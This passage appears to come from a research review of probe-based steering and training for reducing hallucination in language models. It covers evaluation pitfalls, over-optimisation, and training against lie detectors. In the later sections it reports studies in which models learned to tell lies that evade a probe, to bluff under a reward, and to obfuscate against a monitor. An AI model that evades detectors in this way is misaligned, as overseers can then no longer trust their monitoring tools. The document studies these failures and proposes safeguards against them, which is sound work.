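Free-form answers avoid the multiple-choice shortcuts but need a grader. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned a version of GPT-3 on about 22,000 labelled answers. It agreed with human verdicts 90–96% of the time on answers from models left out of its training data, but these were 2021 models without steering. OpenAI has since withdrawn the models behind that grader, and *TruthFlow*, for example, used GPT-4 instead.

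Changing the judge can reverse a result. Sun had Llama-3-8B-Instruct answer all 817 TruthfulQA questions and then critique and revise its answers. Three models each graded the same texts on whether they were both true and informative.

| Judge | First answers | Revised answers | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 61.1% | 64.1% | +3.1 |
| Qwen-235B | 50.9% | 53.6% | +2.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 39.4% | 35.5% | −3.9 |

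The judges disagreed mainly about revisions that were longer than the first answer. For these, the Llama judge's scores showed a gain of 7.1 points and Astra's showed a loss of 7.4. For shorter revisions, none of the three judges' scores showed a clear difference. The comparison was also uneven because the revisions had twice the token limit of the first answers, 595 of which stopped mid-sentence.

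Sun suggests that a strict judge may fail long answers more often because they contain more claims. For example, if each claim independently has a 2% chance of being false, an answer with ten claims has an 18% chance of containing an error, and one with 40 claims has a 55% chance. Determining which judge was right requires human labels.

### Recall questions and long answers

Recall benchmarks such as SimpleQA and TriviaQA test whether a method recovers a name or a date, which TruthfulQA rarely tests. They are also easier to grade because each question has a reference answer. Chandak and colleagues measured how much a reference answer helps models grade answers to mathematics problems, using Scott's π, which is 1 for perfect agreement with the true grades and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The large model DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.72 when it judged answers without the reference and 0.98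 when it matched them to the reference. A model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 0.97 at matching. Grades from multiple-choice versions of the same problems scored 0.26, mostly because models picked right answers that they could not produce themselves.

Matching rules can still give misleading scores. A rule that accepts any response containing the right name rewards a model for listing several candidates. Exact matching can count a vague answer as an error, and it penalises a right answer in an unexpected form, so a method can raise its score by changing the format. In one published correction, the question is what hobble, pencil and dirndl are types of in fashion. The answer changes from "clothing" to "skirt", which is better, although "clothing" was not false.

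For biographies, medical advice and other long answers, an evaluator has to split the text into claims and check each one. The percentage of true claims is not enough, because a system can raise it by making fewer claims. Suppose an answer has 50 true claims and ten false ones, and the new system writes 20 true and two false. The share of true claims rises from 83% to 91%, but the reader loses 30 true claims. The evaluator therefore needs the number of true claims as well as the number of false ones. Prasad and colleagues' test counted both false claims, which fell, and other claims, which rose slightly. Vague wording can also lower the count of false claims, because "in the early twentieth century" is harder to refute than a date.

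### Baselines a result has to beat

Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to set standards for testing steering in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*. They asked that tests use open-ended text, take the model's probabilities into account, allow comparison between behaviours, and include a baseline. One of their examples shows why multiple-choice tests are not enough. They steered Llama 2 7B Chat to accept changes to its own programming. When the prompt offered two options, the model authorised a change to a more formal tone. Without the options, it replied that it could not change its tone without proper authorisation.

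One test measured how steering changes the probability of truthful and hallucinated continuations that GPT-4 had written for 50 prompts. ITI made the truthful ones more likely and the hallucinated ones less likely by similar amounts. Another method, which adds a difference between average activations on multiple-choice answers, mostly made the hallucinated ones less likely. A model can become less likely to give a false answer without becoming more likely to give a true one. But the steered model never wrote an answer in this test, and the only baseline was the same model without steering.

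Later work shows that an unsteered model is too weak a comparison. A claim that hidden states reduce hallucination needs at least these baselines:

| Baseline | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| A prompt to reason first, or to answer only when sure | Better instructions would do as well |
| Few-shot examples from the same labelled data | The labels help, however the method uses them |
| Majority vote over the same number of samples | The gain comes from extra computation |
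| Token-probability threshold with equal abstention | The output already contained the signal |
| Random direction of equal size in the same place | Any disturbance changes some answers |

Sun compared ITI with simple changes to sampling. On the first 100 TruthfulQA questions, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored two points higher when sampling at a temperature of 0.3 than with greedy decoding, and two points lower than greedy decoding with ITI at the best of four strengths. Liao and colleagues had found a seven-point gain for ITI with the same model on a larger test. Sun used a reimplementation of ITI and a different judge, so the two results don't settle whether ITI helps this model, but they do show that a gain of this size can depend on the set-up.

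Small tests make such disagreements likely. Sun's logit-adjusting network scored four points below greedy decoding on the first 100 questions, with a 95% confidence interval from −13 to +5. On all 817 questions it scored two points below, with an interval from −4.9 to +1.1. A study with 100 questions therefore can't reliably detect a gain of a few points, and picking the best of several settings on those questions will often produce an apparent gain of that size by chance.

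Under Sun's checklist, researchers should also report true and informative answers separately, match token limits and use judges from more than one model family. Following it would have exposed several of the problems above.

### Costs to other abilities

A method that passes these tests may still make the model worse at other tasks. For example, Herbster and colleagues' honesty steering lowered MMLU scores by up to 16 points. A broad knowledge test like MMLU is a minimum, and mathematics, coding and instruction following need their own tests.

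Fluency is harder to check automatically. Li and colleagues tracked how well the steered model still predicted ordinary text and how far its predictions had moved. These measures can show that steering changed the model's predictions, but not whether readers would mind the change. Perplexity, which is low when a language model predicts a text well, can improve as writing gets worse, because repetitive text is easy to predict. It could therefore fail to detect the problem with O'Neill and colleagues' steered summaries, most of which were repetitive.

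Lost creativity may be a more basic drawback of reducing hallucination. In *Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs*, Glazer, Orgad and colleagues (2026) looked for parts of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B that support story writing. They replaced the output of one attention head, or a quarter of one feed-forward part, with its average value and measured how much less creative the stories became. They then disabled each of the ten most important parts in turn while the model answered TriviaQA and Natural Questions. Several of these changes raised accuracy by more than disabling 200 randomly chosen parts did, and the answers stayed about the same length.

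The researchers also computed a creativity direction by subtracting the average hidden state of plain stories from that of creative ones. Its cosine similarity with the direction from correct to wrong trivia answers was 0.74 in Qwen and 0.69 in Llama. Steering away from creativity at the highest strength raised TriviaQA accuracy from 50.2% to 54.2% in one model and from 45.0% to 50.0% in the other, and reduced the creativity score by about a quarter in both. Steering towards creativity lowered accuracy to 44.0% and 33.8%.

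The comparison with random parts makes the first experiment fairly convincing. The steering result is weaker because it has no random direction as a control, and in one model steering away from creativity barely changed accuracy except at the highest strength. The creativity score measures how far each sentence departs in meaning from the one before, so incoherent stories can also score well. Exact matching may have counted some right answers as wrong if creative steering made them wordier.

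Glazer and colleagues steered both models towards correct answers and gave them two tests of divergent thinking: finding unusual uses for objects and naming unrelated words. Qwen's score for naming unrelated words fell from 68.1 to 60.7, and the other three scores each fell by less than one point. Steering every response may therefore improve trivia answers but lead to duller stories and fewer ideas. A developer could avoid much of this loss by steering only when a user asks for facts.

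## When outputs are optimised against the probe

Researchers usually measure a probe's accuracy on the model's ordinary answers. Steering, selecting or training for high probe scores favours wrong answers that the probe overrates. The scores can then keep improving while the answers get no better or get worse.

Steering is the simplest case. Before the sigmoid, a linear probe's score is w·h + b. If steering adds αw to the hidden state, the score becomes

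w·(h + αw) + b = (w·h + b) + α‖w‖²

where ‖w‖² is the squared length of w. The increase is the same for every input, true or false. For example, let ‖w‖² be 4 and α be 1, and let a true answer score 1 and a false one −1, which the sigmoid turns into 0.73 and 0.27. After steering, the scores are 5 and 3, or 0.99 and 0.95. The probe now rates the false answer as almost certainly true, even if not a word of it has changed. Steering along a difference of averages δ also raises every score by a constant, α(w·δ).

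Removing a direction has a similar effect. When Yuan and colleagues subtracted the hidden state's entire component along their probe's weights, w·h became zero for every solution, so the probe would have scored right and wrong solutions the same at that point in the network. Yet steering raised the smaller model's accuracy by at most three points.

A fairer check is to score the finished text by running it through the unsteered model, so that only the words can affect the score. Even then, a text that scores well may not be a good answer. In O'Neill and colleagues' work, the passages with the lowest hallucination scores were consistently repetitive.

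### Overrated answers in a large pool

Re-ranking doesn't change the hidden states, but a larger pool of samples is more likely to contain a wrong answer that the probe overrates, just as it is more likely to contain a rare right answer. If 2% of samples are overrated wrong answers, the chance that a pool of N contains at least one is 1 − 0.98^N, which is 8% for four samples, 48% for 32 and almost 100% for 1,000.

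Suppose a model answers a question correctly 30% of the time. Another 2% of its answers are wrong but get the highest probe scores, and the remaining 68% are wrong and get the lowest. Re-ranking N sampled answers then picks a correct answer when the sample contains at least one correct answer and none of the high-scoring wrong ones, which has probability 0.98^N − 0.68^N.

| Samples | Overrated wrong answer in the pool | Right answer returned |
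|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 30% |
| 4 | 8% | 71% |
| 8 | 15% | 81% |
| 32 | 48% | 52% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | almost 0% |

Accuracy peaks at eight samples and then falls. The selected answer's probe score doesn't show this decline, because adding samples can never lower the highest score in the pool.

The classic measurement of this pattern, called over-optimisation, comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings were too expensive for the experiment, so a reward model with six billion parameters took the place of human raters. Its judgements counted as the truth. The researchers trained smaller reward models to imitate it, then chose or trained answers to score well on the imitations. The true score first rose and then fell. For re-ranking, it followed

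R = d(α − βd), with d² = log N − (N − 1)/N

Here d² is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the re-ranked answers and the model's ordinary ones, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. The true score peaks at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance the gain is zero. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using pools of up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for pools of up to 60,000. Larger imitations trained on more data gave better true scores.

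Ordinary noise would not cause such a fall. If a proxy's errors are independent of the truth and both follow bell curves, then a rise in the proxy's score still brings a rise in true quality, reduced by the factor

Var(truth) / (Var(truth) + Var(error))

When the two variances are equal, half of the apparent gain is real. Optimisation causes a real loss only if the errors are worse than this, as with the rare but large errors in the invented example.

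More labels allow more optimisation, but with quickly diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove for a simplified model that the true gain cannot exceed

σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

M is the number of labelled comparisons, K is the permitted divergence from the original model, σ is the spread in true quality, and p is the share of possible responses that suit a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, increasing it further cannot raise this limit. In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons and pools of up to 8,192 answers, the peak gain grew roughly as √(log M), as predicted. When re-ranking N answers, K is close to log N − 1, so N should grow at most in proportion to M. The experiments used reward models for general quality, and the exact limit may differ for a truthfulness probe.

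Published results do not yet show a clear fall in accuracy as truthfulness probes choose from more candidates. Xi and colleagues found the same accuracy on TriviaQA with 32 samples as with 16. Their probe gave similar scores to all the answers to a question, so selection could neither help nor harm much. Gekhman and colleagues' probe did better than random choice when selecting from 1,000 answers, but that comparison doesn't show whether a smaller pool would have done better. When Prasad and colleagues used probes to choose among proposed repairs to false claims, the success rate was still rising at 256 proposals. But Gemini both labelled the probes' training data and graded the repairs, so the success rate would not reveal any mistakes the probes had learned from Gemini.

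### What training can change

Re-ranking can only select from answers the model already writes, whereas training against the probe can lead the model to write answers it almost never wrote before. Training can also change the hidden states that the probe takes as input. A better probe score after training can therefore have several causes. Running the same text through the original model and scoring it with the probe helps to separate them, as does an independent count of true and false claims.

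| What training did | Score on the trained model | Score on the original model | False claims | True claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made answers more accurate | Better | Better | Fewer | As many or more |
| Made answers vaguer | Better | Better | Fewer | Fewer |
| Shifted the hidden states | Better | No better | As many | As many |
| Taught wording that the probe overrates | Better | Better | As many | As many |

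Real training can mix these effects. Counting claims also misses some vagueness, because a vague claim still counts as a claim. Prasad and colleagues also used Gemini to compare 1,000 pairs of answers from their trained and original models for completeness, clarity, specificity and accuracy. Gemini picked the trained model's answer 50.9% of the time, which shows no sign of a general loss of quality.

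*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes training two models that complied with harmful requests, using a probe for harmfulness as the training signal. With a fixed probe, the training loss fell to zero, but the models' harmfulness score stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. Training had shifted the hidden states of harmful and harmless answers together along the probe's direction, much as steering does, until both lay on the "harmless" side of its cut-off. The two kinds of answer remained separable, and a new probe on the trained Llama model had an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.89 before training.

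When the researchers refitted the probe after every training step, harmfulness fell. But the models seldom refused outright, and many of their answers, especially Mistral's, were disrupted text. Results were better when the same method trained Qwen3-14B to be honest. On 100 prompts from the honesty benchmark MASK, honest answers rose from 47% to 63–75%, depending on probe type, and the answers stayed coherent. The researchers appear to have used these same prompts to pick the best version of each model, which would somewhat inflate the figures. New probes still detected dishonesty with an AUROC of 0.98–0.99.

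Hidden states can also change when no probe is involved in training. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) found that a probe could still tell reasoning tasks from factual recall after reinforcement learning, but the direction separating them had a cosine similarity of about 0.45 with the original direction. *RL's Razor* (2025) found that supervised fine-tuning changed hidden states more than reinforcement learning did. On a similarity measure where 1 means unchanged, hidden states before and after training scored 0.56 for supervised fine-tuning and 0.94 for reinforcement learning.

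A probe can even keep working after the model stops answering honestly. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained models on logic puzzles with a reward that could favour bluffing. The model earned b points for declaring that a conclusion follows from the rules, even without proof. It earned r points for declaring that a conclusion does not follow, but only with a valid certificate, which it produced a fraction p of the time. When the conclusion did not follow, bluffing therefore earned b and an honest attempt earned pr on average. Honesty never collapsed when pr was greater than b, but usually did when pr was well below b. After a collapse on the simpler puzzles, a linear probe fitted before training could still read the correct answer from the hidden states. The reward had never depended on that probe, so moving the hidden states past the probe's cut-off would not have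 increased it.

### Training with a lie detector

*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on whether such training produces honesty or evasion. Cundy and Gleave created about 65,000 examples, each with a prompt containing some facts, a user's question about them, one truthful answer and one answer that contradicts the prompt. A linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B's hidden states served as the lie detector. Its output influenced the labels for later training, in which an undetected lie was worth 2, a truthful answer 1 and a detected lie −1.

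If the detector catches a share t of lies and the model cannot tell which ones, lying is worth

2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t

on average. This is less than the 1 point for the truth whenever t is above a third, so even a mediocre detector ought to make honesty the better policy. With reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out its own answers, it did not. In one run, the detector caught 57% of the lies in the original data, so an average lie was worth only 0.29, yet 93% of the trained model's answers were deceptive. The model had learned to tell lies that escaped the detector far more often than average.

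Three conditions favoured honesty. The first was an accurate detector. In one run, the detector caught 95% of lies and only 8% of the trained model's answers were deceptive, but deception usually exceeded 85% when the detector caught fewer than about 70–75%. The second was training on fixed pairs of answers, which gives the model less chance to discover what escapes detection and kept deception below 25% at realistic detection rates. The third was a strong penalty for departing from the original model. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a stronger penalty brought deception close to zero, while a weaker one left about 90% of answers deceptive and undetected.

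Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) extended this approach to larger models in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, and found that undetected deception fell from 34% in a model with one billion parameters to 14% in one with 405 billion. *The Obfuscation Atlas* reports that models can also learn to evade a detector in a realistic coding environment. However, *The Deception Problem* notes that models stay honest when developers keep them close to an honest original model and penalise detected lies heavily.

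These results apply only partly to hallucination. In Cundy and Gleave's examples, the prompt always contains the truth, so the model can be honest without recalling anything. When the model doesn't know the answer, its only honest response is to abstain. If abstaining earns no reward, training would push the model towards false answers that the probe does not flag.

Researchers disagree about whether developers should train on such signals. The main concern, associated with Zvi Mowshowitz's essay *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025), is that developers who train against a monitoring tool may no longer be able to rely on it. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* presents results from its new probes as evidence against a blanket ban. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, argues in *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals in training* (2026)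 that such training could plausibly be very helpful for safety and deserves research. Nanda is unsure whether using it in frontier models would do more good than harm, and considers it too awkward for current training systems to be an imminent risk or benefit.

### Safeguards

Prasad and colleagues scored text with a frozen copy of the original model, so that training could not improve the score by changing the trained model's hidden states, and their reward probes remained useful afterwards. *EDIT* (2026), which trains models to mark exam answers, uses a frozen copy for the same reason. It also checks whether the copy still represents the trained model's judgements, and finds an average divergence of only 0.026 between the two models' probabilities for each mark. However, a frozen copy doesn't protect against misleading wording. Cundy and Gleave's detector also read the original model's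 hidden states, and some of their models still learned to evade it.

A second probe, kept out of steering, selection and training, can reveal some of these failures. If each probe misses 2% of wrong answers and their errors are independent, both miss only 0.04%. Two probes trained on the same answers will share many errors, so the second one needs different training data. It may also be inaccurate on the new kinds of answers the model gives after training. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) found that trained detectors barely beat simple prompting on unfamiliar cases. If a developer uses the second probe to choose the number of samples or the length of training, it becomes part of the optimisation and is no longer an independent check.

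After training, the developer needs to label the new model's answers, because old labels can go out of date. *TruthRL* (2025) suggests this after testing a reward that already distinguished right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and finding no benefit from adding labels of what the model knew before training. The developer can use the fresh labels to test the old probe and fit a new one. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) recommends reporting results for both probes before concluding that the model's representations have changed. If the new probe works and the old one does not, the model probably still has the information but represents it differently. If both fail, the information may be gone, or a linear probe may no longer be able to read it.

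When the information has only moved within the model's hidden states, a developer may be able to repair the old probe without labels. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) does this by running the same text through both versions of the model and fitting a linear map between their hidden states. This restored the probes' performance in all nine cases tested, but it doesn't make the model's answers more accurate.

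The last safeguard is to limit the optimisation itself. For re-ranking, this means choosing N by accuracy on held-out labelled questions and stopping where accuracy peaks. For training, the usual objective is

reward − β × (divergence from the original model)

where a larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point. Gao and colleagues found that this penalty worked much like stopping early and did not improve the true score at a given divergence. They also found that reinforcement learning diverges much further than re-ranking for the same gain, so a limit that suits one method may not suit the other.

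In Cundy and Gleave's experiments, the penalty helped partly because the original model was already mostly honest. If the original model hallucinates, a strong penalty also preserves its false answers. The developer therefore has to choose the penalty strength β by counting right answers, wrong answers and abstentions on labelled questions held out from training.
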